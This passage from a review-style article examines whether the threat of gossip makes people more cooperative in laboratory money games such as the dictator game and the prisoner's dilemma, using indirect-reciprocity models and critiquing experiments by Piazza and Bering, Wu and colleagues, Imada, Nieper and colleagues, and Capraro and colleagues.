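# The threat of gossip: what reputation does for cooperation in laboratory games when it carries no consequences

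## What is the threat of gossip, and why might it change behaviour?

A person faces the threat of gossip when they know, before making a decision, that others may talk about it afterwards. Psychologists and economists study its effects with simple games played for money, in which a player can pay to make someone else better off. Their findings conflict. In *Concerns about reputation via gossip promote generous allocations in an economic game*, Piazza and Bering (2008) reported that people shared money more generously when they expected a third person to hear about their choice, although the increase was statistically significant only when that person could identify them. In *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior*, Capraro, Giardini and colleagues (2016) found that players who were told their partner would rate them from one to five stars cooperated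 about as often as players who expected no rating. Cooperation rose in a later experiment, in which participants believed another player would use the ratings to pick a partner.

Capraro and colleagues concluded that the threat of gossip works only when the consequences of a reputation are evident. A consequence here is any later difference in a person's earnings or opportunities that depends on their reputation. The rival view is that people also want a good reputation for its own sake, and will pay for one even if it earns them nothing. Both views may be partly right. They are hard to tell apart because, in most situations where people gossip, a good reputation is pleasant to have and also improves a person's earnings or opportunities.

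### Gossiper, listener and target

Reputation here means what others believe about a person's past conduct, whether they saw it themselves, heard about it, or learned of it from a score such as a star rating. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* uses a wider definition that includes a person's qualities and attributes, but anonymous players in a laboratory game can learn little about each other beyond what each has done.

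Gossip is information or judgement about an absent person that one person passes to another. It involves a gossiper, a listener and a target, who is the person discussed. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) call these three the sender, receiver and target, and they count an exchange as gossip if the target is absent or unaware of it. The definition does not require malice. When they asked 309 Dutch adults to report on gossip they had just sent or received, about 36 per cent of the reports were negative, 33 per cent positive and the rest neutral.

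The members of the triad have different things at stake. The target has to give something up to behave well. The listener can benefit from accurate news about a possible partner. The gossiper often gains nothing directly and may make an enemy.

### Four games

Researchers mostly use one of four games. In each game, one choice earns the player the most money in that round, and researchers count how often people choose a more generous option.

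In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives, say, 10 coins and decides how many to give to a second player, who must accept the division. A dictator who cares only about money gives nothing, since the other player cannot respond.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players make their choices at the same time. Capraro and colleagues gave each player 10 cents to keep or give to the other, and doubled any gift. Each player ends with 20 cents if both give and 10 cents if both keep. If only one gives, that player ends with nothing and the other with 30 cents. A player earns 10 cents more by keeping, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both keep than if they both give.

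The public goods game extends this problem to a group. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) describes the version that Feinberg and colleagues used in 2014, in which four players receive 10 points each, choose how many to put into a common fund, and share the fund equally after the experimenter doubles it. Each contributed point returns half a point to every player, so the giver loses half a point and each of the others gains half a point. Each player ends with 20 points if everyone contributes everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends with 25 points and the others with 15.

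In the trust game, as described in Nowak and Sigmund's (2005) review *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, a trustee receives three times what an investor sends. Suppose an investor with 10 coins sends 4. The trustee receives 12 and may return any part of it. If the trustee returns 6, the investor finishes with 12 coins and the trustee with 6. If the trustee returns nothing, the investor finishes with 6 and the trustee with 12. An investor who expects nothing back will send nothing, and both lose the chance of a gain. Gossip about trustees is useful here because the next investor would like to know who pays back.

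When the same two people play any of the last three games repeatedly, they have a reason to behave well apart from reputation, because the partner can retaliate. Researchers remove that reason through stranger matching, in which players change partners each round and seldom or never meet the same person again. A cheated player can then take revenge only on somebody else. Nowak and Sigmund point out that this works poorly, because if players respond to one bad experience by defecting against everyone afterwards, many innocent people suffer before the damage reaches the original wrongdoer. To target the right person, players need information about what that person did to others, which gossip can supply.

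### From the act to its consequence

Gossip harms its target only if someone sees the act, attributes it to the target and passes it on, and a listener believes the report and acts on it. If any of these steps fails, the threat is empty.

A simulation in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) shows how much cooperation can depend on being observed. Simulated players chose whether to help one another, and on average ten randomly chosen bystanders observed each choice. Over the long run, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the total in populations of 20, 47 per cent in populations of 50 and 18 per cent in populations of 100. Ten bystanders are half of a population of 20 but only a tenth of a population of 100, so defectors in larger populations more often met players who had not seen them defect.

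Attribution requires a label that stays with the person, though it need not be a real name. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski in which Swiss students played under pseudonyms. Whenever a student stood to receive money, everyone could see that student's past choices to give or refuse. Players can have reputations under pseudonyms within a game like this one, but those reputations do not follow them outside it unless someone can connect the pseudonym with a face.

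Whether people pass such information on is harder to establish in a laboratory, because the experimenter often does it for them. Dores Cruz and colleagues sent their participants text messages four times a day for ten days and collected 5,284 reports of gossip. About 61 per cent had some bearing on the target's trustworthiness, but only 15 per cent concerned a broken social norm. Participants also valued their relationship with the person they gossiped with far more than their relationship with the target (71 against 48 on a scale of 100), which is consistent with people choosing listeners they consider safe. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* notes a reason for such caution: gossip is an easy way to punish a free rider, but it is risky if the target finds out who talked. People may therefore readily share news of bad conduct with their friends without it ever reaching the person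 who deals with the target next.

Listeners seem to believe gossip readily. The Dutch participants rated the truth of what they heard at 6.37 out of 7 on average and called 63 per cent of it definitely true. Hearing the same thing from several sources had no detectable effect on belief, and a conflict of interest between gossiper and target lowered it only slightly. Fonseca and Peters (2017) argue that people ought to rely less on gossip when it is inaccurate, because they may otherwise trust the wrong partner, but the support they could cite came from simulations.

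The listener must then act on the gossip. In the diary reports, listeners whose opinion of the target had improved said they were more willing to help that person and less inclined to avoid them, but nobody checked whether they acted on these intentions. Wittek and Giardini (2023), in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, doubt that the effect is usually strong. They argue that people gossip mainly because they enjoy it, and that gossip affects reputations only when social norms are foremost in people's minds.

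A listener may also be unable to act on gossip. Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, simulated groups that played a public goods game and exchanged gossip between rounds. Groups of four sustained cooperation when they could select some of their members based on gossip. When all four places were permanent, agents could not remove the defectors they had heard about, and cooperation died out even at the highest level of gossip simulated.

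### When the threat is strong enough

These considerations fit into one condition. A player cooperates if

c < pD + m

Here c is the cost of cooperating, and p is the chance that the report reaches someone who can act on it. D is the difference in later payoff between having a good name and a bad one. The last term, m, is image value, which is what a good opinion is worth to the player apart from any consequence. p depends on whether someone sees the player's choice, attributes it to the player and passes it on. D depends on whether the people who hear the report believe it and act on it, since a bad name does not lower the player's later payoff among people who disbelieve it or cannot respond to it.

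In an invented example, a player thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that someone will see the act, a 90 per cent chance that the observer will know who did it, and a 50 per cent chance that the observer will tell the next partner. Multiplying these gives p = 0.36. If a good reputation with that partner is worth 2 coins (D), then pD is 0.72. Cooperating costs 1 coin, so a player interested only in money defects, but a player who also values a stranger's good opinion at more than 0.28 of a coin cooperates. All these quantities are the player's own estimates at the moment of choice, so a false belief that people will talk can encourage cooperation as much as a true one, at least until the player learns it is false.

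The later payoff in D can take several forms. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* distinguishes indirect reciprocity, where someone else later helps the cooperator, from partner choice, where others select the cooperator for future dealings. Other forms are ostracism, which excludes a person from the group and so from its earnings, and a cash bonus that depends on ratings.

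Image value is the value a person places on being well thought of, apart from any consequences. Suppose one player gives because the next partner will check the record, and another gives because it would be painful to have a stranger think badly of them. If there is no next partner, only the second player still has their reason to give. Researchers sometimes try to measure this motive with a questionnaire about how much participants care what others think. The answers capture reputational concern, which is only a rough guide to m, because a person may care about others' opinions because of what those opinions usually lead to.

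Adding an audience to a game does not separate the two motives, because publicity both raises pD and allows m to take effect. In their 2005 review, Nowak and Sigmund report that many players become more than twice as likely to donate when they know that others will learn of their choice. In games of that kind, later donors can see a player's score and reward it, so the increase could come from either motive.

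For a cleaner test, the experimenter removes the consequences by ending the game after one decision, or by sending the report to someone who has no further dealings with the target. Then pD is zero, the condition becomes c < m, and any extra cooperation compared with a control group measures image value alone. The control group is essential because some people give even without the threat of gossip. Several experiments in the same review found donations from players who knew that nobody would hear of them. For those players, the satisfaction of helping in effect already offsets the cost c.

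The results of such a test can be misread in two ways. First, participants may not believe that nothing will follow, particularly if the listener knows who they are and could run into them the next day. In that case pD is above zero, whatever the design intended. Second, a null result shows only that m was too small to cover c for most of the people whose decision it might have changed, not that m is zero. A player in the prisoner's dilemma above has to give up all 10 cents or none, so an image value of 4 cents has no visible effect. A dictator dividing 10 coins can improve their image slightly by giving one extra coin. The same modest concern for appearances could therefore increase giving in the dictator game and have no visible effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

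### The rule of indirect reciprocity

Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 work on indirect reciprocity gives the best-known answer to how good information must be before consequences alone can sustain cooperation among strangers. Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have a record of helping others. In their model, a donor and a recipient meet at random, and the donor can give up an amount c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. Some players are defectors, who never help, and others are discriminators, who help unless they know that the recipient refused to help when last asked. A player knows a given partner's reputation with probability q.

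The shortest way to the result uses the payoff matrix in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*. Suppose that everyone is a discriminator and that each player gives once and receives once. Everyone pays c and gains b, and so earns b − c. Now put a single defector among them. The defector pays nothing. With probability q the partner knows the defector's record and refuses to help, and with probability 1 − q the partner does not know it and helps, so the defector earns (1 − q)b on average. Discriminators do better if

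b − c > (1 − q)b

which simplifies to qb > c, or

q > c/b.

If b = 2 and c = 1, a discriminator earns 1. When players know the reputations of 40 per cent of their partners, a defector earns 1.2 and defection spreads. At 75 per cent, the defector earns only 0.5. The two earn the same at 50 per cent, so cooperation can be stable only if players know the reputations of more than half their partners. Both experiments above with known stakes have this ratio of cost to benefit. The Swiss students paid 2 francs to give 4, and the players in Capraro and colleagues' experiment paid 10 cents to give 20. In the dictator game, a coin given away is worth one coin to the recipient, so strangers who took turns giving each other a coin would gain nothing. There c/b is 1, and no amount of information is enough to make cooperation stable.

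The rule is a special case of c < pD + m. In this case, the image value m is zero, p is the probability q that the next donor knows the player's record, and D is the benefit b that a donor gives to a player with a good reputation and withholds from a player with a bad one.

It is also only a minimum. In the full model, players meet over several rounds, taking either role with equal chance, and a defector keeps a clean record until the first refusal. Discriminators therefore need the average number of rounds to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, that is 3 rounds if everyone knows everyone's record, 5 if q is 0.75, and 11 if q is 0.6. The number of rounds matters through D, because a good name lasts only until the player's next decision as a donor. If w is the probability of another round, the player can expect to be a recipient w/(2 − w) times before then. In a game that averages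 five rounds, w is 0.8 and the expected number is two thirds. The good name is then worth two thirds of b, or 1.33, so q has to be above 0.75 to make up for a cost of 1.

Several assumptions lie behind this result:

- The population is large and mixes at random, and the same two players never meet twice.
- A reputation records only whether the player helped at the last opportunity, and what people know of it is true.
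- Discriminators give an unknown partner the benefit of the doubt.
- Strategies spread according to what they earn, by inheritance or imitation. Nobody has to work out the sums.
- There are already enough discriminators. In the simple version with b = 2, c = 1 and q = 0.75, they must make up more than a third of the population, or defectors win despite the good information.

The assumption about reputations has drawn the most criticism. A discriminator who refuses to help a known defector has still refused, and the next partner sees a bad record. Punishing defectors therefore harms the punisher's own reputation, and it is not obvious why a self-interested player would do it. Human players seem to notice the problem. According to the 2005 review, people who had turned down a defector were more inclined to give in the following round, as if to repair their own standing. *Social norms and group-bounded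 indirect reciprocity* reports that later theorists found such simple scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once players sometimes fail to help when they meant to. Ohtsuki and Iwasa then identified eight norms, the "leading eight", that can. All eight distinguish a justified refusal from an unjustified one, so listeners need gossip about the recipient's past as well as the donor's.

Another simulation from 1998 bears directly on the dispute between Capraro and colleagues and the earlier experimenters. When Nowak and Sigmund let some strategies consult both the recipient's score and the donor's own, between 55 and 80 per cent of interactions were cooperative, depending on the set-up. When strategies looked only at the donor's own score, cooperation fell below 0.1 per cent. Players then gained nothing by protecting their own image, because nobody treated those with good scores differently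 from those with bad ones. But the simulated players had no image value by construction (m was zero), whereas m has to be measured in people.

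## How do people respond when a single decision may be gossiped about?

Piazza and Bering used a dictator game in which each participant divided a sum between themselves and an anonymous second player. They told half of the participants that the second player would discuss the decision with a third person. Some of this half had already given the third person identifying information about themselves. Only these identified participants gave significantly more than people who expected no gossip.

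Piazza and Bering describe a design in which the decision led to nothing beyond the conversation. By that account, pD was zero and the extra giving measures image value. But giving rose reliably only when givers were identified, which was the condition where a consequence was easiest to imagine. Identification raises m, because the listener can think worse of a particular person. It may also raise pD if the giver expects to meet that listener again.

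The experiment also gives only weak evidence that the identified and the anonymous givers responded differently, because a significant increase in one group and a non-significant increase in the other do not show that the groups differ. The participants who expected gossip were split between the two conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of an anonymous listener.

In *How the grapevine keeps you in line*, Beersma and Van Kleef (2011) varied both whether other people would know what the participant had done and how likely those people were to gossip. The publisher's summary, *The threat of gossip can rein in selfishness* (2011), describes the procedure. Each participant believed that they belonged to a group that would interact by computer and then face to face. The experimenters told them that they had been randomly picked to distribute 100 tickets for a cash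 lottery and could keep tickets or give them away. If a donated ticket won, the whole group would share the prize, as Beersma explained in Zócalo Public Square's *The Social Upside of Workplace Gossip*. Half of the participants heard that nobody in the group would learn how many tickets they had kept, and half heard that everyone would know the exact number. The experimenters also described the other members as either prone to gossip or unlikely to do so.

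Participants were most generous when the group would know their choice and liked to gossip. Even then, most kept more than an equal share.

Participants whose choices were public all expected the whole group to know how many tickets they had kept, whether or not its members were gossips. Gossip within the group could therefore reveal nothing new, yet the prospect of it made these participants more generous. That suggests people mind others talking about a selfish act, beyond minding that others know about it. Another possible explanation is that learning the group gossiped told participants something about the people they were about to meet, and someone who had just kept 80 tickets may have expected a worse reception from them. As far as these accounts go, Beersma and Van Kleef told participants nothing about a later payment that depended on the gossip, but the group could snub a selfish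 member at the face-to-face meeting, so it is hard to call pD zero in that design.

### When the listener is the next partner

Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2015), in *When does gossip promote generosity?*, varied whether participants would later depend on the person who heard the gossip. Participants expected to play a series of games, and in the first they divided 100 lottery tickets between themselves and a partner. Some learned that this partner would tell their next partner how generous they had been, others that the partner would tell someone in an unrelated study, and the rest that the partner could tell nobody. The next partner and the stranger would hear the same information, but only the next partner could act on it.

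*Psst! Research Says that Gossip Can Make Us More Generous* (Center for Public Interest Communications, 2015) reports that participants gave an average of 48 tickets when their next partner would hear about their decision, and 32 when a stranger or nobody would. Across three studies, Wu and colleagues found that people gave more when the gossip would reach a future partner than when it would reach someone they would never meet.

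This is evidence against a large image value, because gossip to a stranger leaves D at zero, and participants could have acted on even a slight concern for appearances by giving a few more tickets. But the first partner received the tickets in every condition, so a participant who wanted that partner's good opinion already had a reason to give. The experiment measures only the effect of adding one more listener, and a second stranger's opinion may add little to that reason.

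Imada (2023) reports in *The Relative Effectiveness of Positive and Negative Gossip in Promoting Prosocial Giving* that Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, in a 2016 paper on reputation management, found that gossip increased generosity even when it had a single recipient. This is to be expected if the consequence matters, provided the giver will depend on that recipient. If a player has n future partners and each hears the news with probability p, the material incentive is npD, which can exceed the cost even when n is 1. Ten listeners who will never meet the player again add nothing to this incentive, but they could still add to image value if being thought mean by ten people is worse than being thought mean by one.

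Later experimenters have usually told participants precisely what the listener would learn and when. In *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, the recipient rated how trustworthy, friendly, considerate and generous the giver was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of the participants knew in advance that these ratings would appear on another player's screen just before that player decided how far to trust the giver with money. The ratings did appear, so there was no deception for participants to detect. This design leaves little doubt that D is above zero, but we cannot tell from it whether participants were also giving for the sake of their image.

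### What the questionnaires measure

Wu and colleagues tried to answer that question by asking participants about their motives. Concern for reputation explained more of the extra giving than did the benefits participants expected from future partners, which explained little of it. This is puzzling because the main result was that people gave more only when the listener could repay them.

Imada and colleagues reported a similar combination in 2021. Their participants first played as dictators and expected to be trustees in a trust game afterwards. The recipient could tell the investor either how kind, cooperative and trustworthy the dictator was, or how mean, selfish and untrustworthy. In a control condition, the recipient could not send a message. According to Imada's later account, the prospect of either kind of message increased giving, and concern for reputation explained the increase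 better than how much trust dictators expected from the investor.

In Imada's 2023 experiment, 240 British participants each divided 100 points, worth 5 pence apiece, with a second player. The second player could then send a third player a favourable message, an unfavourable message, or nothing. The third player decided on a bonus of up to 100 points for the participant. For half of the participants, the bonus started at zero and the third player could add points. The other half started with the full 100 points, and the third player could take some away. The possible payoffs were the same for both groups.

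Participants gave 55.9 points when they expected positive gossip, 49.6 when they expected negative gossip and 44.0 when they expected none. Only the difference between positive gossip and no gossip was significant. Whether the third player added to the bonus or subtracted from it made no detectable difference to this pattern. Imada had suggested that people who stood to lose money might be especially sensitive to negative gossip, but the data did not support this.

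After the decision, participants rated their reputational concern on a five-point scale and stated the bonus they expected. Imada then ran a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Leaving out the expected bonus for simplicity, it fits two equations:

R = r₀ + αX

G = g₀ + δX + βR

X is 1 for a participant who faces gossip and 0 for one who does not. R is reputational concern, and G is the number of points given. In the first equation, α estimates how much gossip raises concern. In the second, β estimates how much more people give for each one-point rise in concern. The indirect effect, αβ, is the part of the increase in giving that comes from greater concern, and δ is the rest of the increase.

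Positive gossip raised reputational concern from about 2.6 to 3.8, so α is roughly 1.2. The indirect effect through concern was 5.8 points, which implies that each extra point of concern went with about 4.7 more points given. Concern therefore accounts for about half of the 11.9-point total increase in giving. The indirect effect through the expected bonus was not significant. Imada concluded that gossip works through reputational concern rather than expected benefits.

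Four things make this conclusion weaker than it sounds.

- **Only the gossip was random.** Random assignment justifies reading α as a cause. It does nothing for β, because people chose their own level of concern, so to speak. Those who worry about their reputation may be more generous for other reasons. Participants also answered after they had given, and someone who has just given away 60 points may look for an explanation and find one on the questionnaire.

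- **The scale partly restates the treatment.** One of its three items was "Possible talk by Person B about my decision played an important role". In the control condition, Person B could not talk. Participants there had little reason to agree, so concern was bound to be higher in the gossip conditions, whatever people's motives were.

- **Agreement does not reveal why the talk mattered.** A participant who gave 60 points purely to earn a bonus would also agree that possible talk played an important role. So would one who could not bear to be called selfish.

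- **The expected bonus is not D.** What should move a self-interested giver is the difference between the bonus they expect after giving generously and the bonus they expect after giving nothing. Imada asked only for the bonus they expected after what they had actually given.

The last problem is the most serious for the claim that expected benefits do not matter. Participants reported the bonus they expected, but not how it depended on their gift. Suppose one participant faces gossip, gives 50 points and expects a bonus of 50, but would have expected only 10 after giving nothing. A second participant faces no gossip and expects 50 whatever they give. Both report 50, even though giving raised only the first participant's expected bonus. A mediation analysis that uses these answers finds no difference between them, although the first may have given for purely financial reasons. An experimenter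 could avoid this by asking each participant what bonus they would expect after several different gifts.

Giving was 5.6 points higher with negative gossip, but this increase was not significant. The indirect effect through concern, 4.9 points, was significant. This can happen because the two estimates have different amounts of noise. Imada took the result as evidence that negative gossip also promotes generosity, but the randomized comparison is better evidence on that question, and it was inconclusive.

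Imada's payment scheme may also have made image value matter more relative to money. Only one participant, drawn at random, received their earnings. With 240 participants, each point was worth about a fiftieth of a penny on average, whether a participant gave it away or received it as a bonus. This shrinks c and D by the same factor, but it does not obviously shrink the value of being well thought of. When the expected payment is this small, even a slight wish to look kind can outweigh it.

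Another result from Wu and colleagues suggests that the questionnaires measure both motives. They distinguished "proselfs", who put their own earnings first, from "prosocials", who also give weight to what others earn. The prospect of gossip to a future partner raised giving more among proselfs, perhaps partly because prosocials already gave a good deal without it and had less room to increase. But reputational concern also accounted for a larger share of the effect among proselfs. One would expect this if reputational concern includes worry that a bad reputation will reduce one's earnings, but it would be odd if the concern were only about being liked for its own sake.

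### Gossip about honesty

*When and why does observability increase honesty?* (Nieper, Beersma and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of being seen from the effect of being talked about, without deceiving anyone. Participants rolled a die 30 times in private and reported each result. In the first study, they earned one US cent for every point they reported. Nobody could check an individual roll, but honest reports should average about 3.5, so a higher group average means that some people lied.

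Some die rollers reported without another participant watching. For others, another participant saw the reports. In the gossip condition, this observer also wrote a note about the die roller to the die roller's partner for the next task. Die rollers did not yet know that this task would be a trust game. The second study added a condition in which the observer sent gossip to the next partner but the task with that partner paid nothing. It also replaced the free-form notes with five fixed statements, from "reported truthfully all the time" to "reported untruthfully all the time".

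The two studies had 907 and 894 participants, counting observers. The average reported rolls were:

| What the die roller expected | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No other participant would see the reports | 3.93 | 3.67 |
| Another participant would see them | 4.02 | 3.64 |
| The observer would also tell the partner in a paid task | 3.81 | 3.56 |
| The observer would also tell the partner in an unpaid task | not tested | 3.63 |

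An observer alone had no detectable effect on honesty in either study. Capraro and colleagues similarly found that ratings without consequences left cooperation unchanged. Gossip to a partner in a paid task did reduce lying. In Study 1 the average was 0.21 lower than with an observer alone, or about 6 cents over 30 rolls. Participants with an observer overclaimed by about 16 cents each, and those who faced gossip by about 9. In Study 2 the difference was only 0.08 and just missed significance even on the more lenient one-sided test (p = 0.07). When Nieper and colleagues pooled the studies, gossip to a paid partner clearly reduced lying compared with both other conditions.

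The unpaid condition should be the most informative, because it keeps the gossip and removes the money. Its average of 3.63 did not differ significantly from that of any other condition, including the 3.56 for gossip with money at stake. Nieper and colleagues interpret the result as support for indirect reciprocity, because gossip increased honesty only when the listener could affect the target's earnings. That interpretation is reasonable, but establishing it directly would require a significant difference between paid and unpaid gossip, which the study did not find.

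The notes affected how much partners trusted the die rollers. Partners in Study 1 could send a die roller up to 10 cents, which the experimenters tripled. They sent an average of 6.6 cents when the note suggested the roller was honest, 3.4 cents when it suggested dishonesty, and 6.0 cents when there was no note. A bad note therefore reduced trust much more than a good note increased it, apparently because people assume that a stranger is honest until they hear otherwise.

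Lying was still profitable. Someone who reported 30 sixes would earn about 75 cents more than the honest average and would lose at most 30 cents if a suspicious partner sent nothing. Fairly few messages also portrayed the die roller as dishonest (34 of 198 notes in Study 1 and 25 of 238 statements in Study 2). Die rollers could not have made this calculation, because they learned the rules of the trust game only afterwards. They had to guess how large the consequences would be, and on average they seem to have been more cautious than the stakes required.

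Reputational concern explained less of gossip's effect on lying than of its effect on giving. In Study 1, it explained some of the difference between gossip and an observer alone, with an indirect effect of 0.04 and a direct effect of 0.23. That is about 15 per cent of the total, whereas Imada's figures imply about half. Study 2 found no significant mediation. Nieper and colleagues used items closer to image value, such as whether it was important that an observer saw the participant in a positive way. The smaller share might mean that image matters less than the earlier questionnaires implied, or that lying to an experimenter and giving to a partner have different causes. The timing is also a problem, because participants answered after the trust game, when trustees already knew how much their partner had sent them.

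In the unpaid condition of Study 2, participants reported an average concern of 4.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.23 when money was at stake and 3.87 with an observer alone. The differences between the unpaid condition and the others were too small to support a firm conclusion. People may still care what a listener thinks when no money is at stake, but not enough to change what they do.

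### Do people bring everyday expectations into the laboratory?

Outside the laboratory, somebody who hears that you were mean can usually do something about it eventually. Participants may be used to this, and so be generous even when the listener is powerless. If so, the view that gossip works through its consequences could still hold where an experimenter has removed them, and what looks like image value would be a mistaken or habitual estimate of pD.

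The diary study by Dores Cruz and colleagues supports the first half of the argument. Participants answered 9,923 text-message surveys, and in just over half they described gossip they had sent or received since the previous message. About three quarters of this gossip was based on first-hand experience. Anyone living among people like these has good reason to expect others to discuss what they do.

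The evidence that such talk has consequences is thinner. At the start of the study, participants rated their relationships with the 15 people they dealt with most often, so Dores Cruz and colleagues could compare how a participant valued someone before and after hearing gossip about them. They analysed the 335 reports in which a participant received gossip that bore on the trustworthiness of one of the 15. When the gossip portrayed the target as more trustworthy, participants valued the relationship more than before. The resulting changes in their intentions toward the target were small. For each additional point of trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, willingness to help rose by 0.12 points and the inclination to avoid fell by 0.08, also on seven-point scales. Willingness to confront the target rose by 0.09, perhaps because people are readier to have a difficult conversation with someone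 they value.

These are correlations between gossip and intentions, so they cannot show that hearing the gossip caused the change. Who talks to whom may also protect the target. Participants rated the relationship between their gossip partner and the target about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale when the gossip concerned a broken norm than when it did not. News of bad behaviour apparently tends to travel among people who were not especially attached to the target, and the target has less to lose with them than with close friends.

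More importantly, the diary covers people who pass on or receive gossip, not people deciding whether to be generous while others might talk. Only the experiments can show whether everyday expectations affect those decisions, and for the experiments the explanation can take two forms that lead to different predictions.

One explanation is that participants may think their decision could have consequences after all. This fits the dictators in Piazza and Bering's study and the groups in Beersma and Van Kleef's study well, and it doesn't assume that participants act out of habit or by mistake. A participant who expects to sit down with the group in ten minutes is right to think about how the group will receive them.

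In the other form, people may respond to exposure out of habit, even when they understand that nobody can trace the act to them. The same idea underlies experiments that display pictures of watching eyes. Some support comes from another experiment by Piazza and Bering (2008), in which participants could punish another player's behaviour. They punished more when they expected a further player to learn of their decision than when it stayed private, even if that player would not learn their name. A habit of behaving well in public would explain this result, since an anonymous punisher has no reputation to protect outside the game. Image value would also explain it, since a person may want a stranger to approve of an act without knowing who did it.

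Exposure of this kind seems to do little in the dictator game. In *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, Winking found that revealing donors' decisions to recipients did not substantially change donors' behavior. Winking also pointed out that people outside the laboratory rarely know exactly what someone did without knowing who did it. If participants had relied on everyday habits, they should have acted as if recipients knew who they were, and given more.

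Wu and colleagues' results are even harder to reconcile with a strong habit of becoming generous at the prospect of gossip. Their participants heard that a partner would talk about them, but gave substantially more only if the listener was someone they would deal with next. Such a habit would have led them to give more when the listener was a stranger too.

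## What happened when players were rated and the rating changed nothing?

In every condition of Wu and colleagues' experiment, the partner who received the tickets was an audience. Capraro and colleagues tested how this closer audience affects behaviour. They told some players that the partner would grade their behaviour and that neither could affect the other's later earnings. In two further studies, they attached consequences to the grade.

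The participants were 962 people in the United States who worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. All of them had passed a test of the rules. They played the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which a player can give up 10 cents to give the partner 20.

### A grade that led nowhere

In Study 1, 96 players made their choice without hearing anything about ratings. Another 95 first learned that their partner would see their choice and could rate it from one to five stars. The instructions told both groups that neither partner could affect the other's bonus later in the task. If players believed this, pD was zero. Other participants did in fact rate these choices.

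The rated players cooperated about as often as the unrated ones (p = 0.749). Capraro and colleagues show the percentages only as bars in a chart, but the size of the difference follows from their test statistic, Z = −0.32, which is roughly the difference divided by its standard error. For groups of this size, when about half of the players cooperate, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/96 + 1/95)) = 0.072

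or 7.2 percentage points. The two groups therefore differed by about 2 points. If the minus sign means the same here as in the other comparisons in the paper, the rated players were slightly more cooperative.

Players could earn a high rating by giving up 10 cents to cooperate. The 95 raters whose partner had cooperated gave an average of 4.91 stars, while the 93 whose partner had defected gave an average of 2.14. Raters who had defected themselves were more lenient toward defectors, giving them 2.80 stars on average, and a few gave four or five. Raters who had cooperated gave defectors an average of 1.48 stars and never more than three.

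Players also responded to their partners' stars. Capraro and colleagues told three more groups that their partner had scored one, three or five stars in an earlier test. They didn't explain what the test had measured, and no test had taken place. Players cooperated much less with one-star partners than the baseline group did with partners they knew nothing about. The paper gives the effect as 29 per cent, but the printed test statistic works out at about 25 percentage points. Three or five stars made no detectable difference. A bad report mattered more than a good one, as in Nieper and colleagues' trust game, although Capraro and colleagues point out that players may have found the five-star claim harder to believe.

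That drop gives an estimate of what a bad rating would cost a player if it carried over into later games. A partner who is 25 percentage points less likely to give 20 cents costs the player 5 cents on average. Giving up 10 cents to avoid a one-star rating would therefore pay off only if the player expected more than two such games, and the rated players in Study 1 had none to expect.

Raters rewarded cooperation, and players treated people with poor ratings worse, yet the prospect of a rating hardly changed what players did. This is weaker evidence that image value is small than it seems, because unrated players were already exposed to their partner's private opinion. Each of the four outcomes pays a different amount, so players can work out their partner's choice from their own earnings. Someone who gave and ended with nothing knows that the partner kept the money. The experiment therefore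 measured only the effect of asking the partner to express that opinion in stars.

It also involved no gossip, because the instructions did not tell the rated players that anyone besides their partner would see the stars. In the experiments by Piazza and Bering and by Beersma and Van Kleef, participants expected people to talk about them to others. A person may not mind what their partner thinks but still dislike the idea of the partner telling somebody else.

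### A vague promise of future work

In Study 2, Capraro and colleagues told 96 new players that their ratings would be stored in a database and used to select participants for further tasks. The paper describes the promised task as particularly rewarding, but the printed instructions do not say what it would pay, and players had to infer that more stars would improve their chances.

Players therefore had to guess at D. Suppose a player thought cooperating would raise their chance of selection by 5 percentage points. Cooperating meant giving up 10 cents, which is 5 per cent of 2 dollars, so it made financial sense only if the future task was worth more than 2 dollars to them. A player who expected another task of the same kind, paying a few cents, had no financial reason to cooperate.

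Cooperation was again not significantly higher than among the unrated players in Study 1. The printed figures, Z = −0.57 and p = 0.453, do not match. A Z of 0.57 gives a p of about 0.57, and a p of 0.453 requires a Z of 0.75, so someone probably swapped the digits in Z. Either value of Z implies that cooperation was only about 4 or 5 points higher.

### Being chosen for another game

In Study 3, each participant played the prisoner's dilemma once without being rated, then learned that they would play it again with a new partner, Person A. The experimenters would report the participant's choice in this second game to Person B, who would rate it from one to five stars. Person C would then see the ratings of five players, including the participant, and choose one of them for another game. A participant whom Person C did not choose would earn nothing more.

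Some participants played the first game with a random partner. The others chose a partner from a list of five people, who supposedly had different ratings, from one to five stars, from an earlier test, but they actually played with a random partner too. The second stage was identical for everyone.

Capraro and colleagues report how many players switched between the two games, and the overall rates follow from those counts.

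| First partner | Cooperated in first game | Cooperated in second game | Defectors who switched | Cooperators who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 55 of 104 (53%) | 72 of 104 (69%) | 20 of 49 | 3 of 55 |
| Chosen from a list | 69 of 122 (57%) | 85 of 122 (70%) | 16 of 53 | 0 of 69 |
| Both groups | 124 of 226 (55%) | 157 of 226 (69%) | 36 of 102 | 3 of 124 |

(The paper gives the second group 123 members but accounts for the choices of only 122.)

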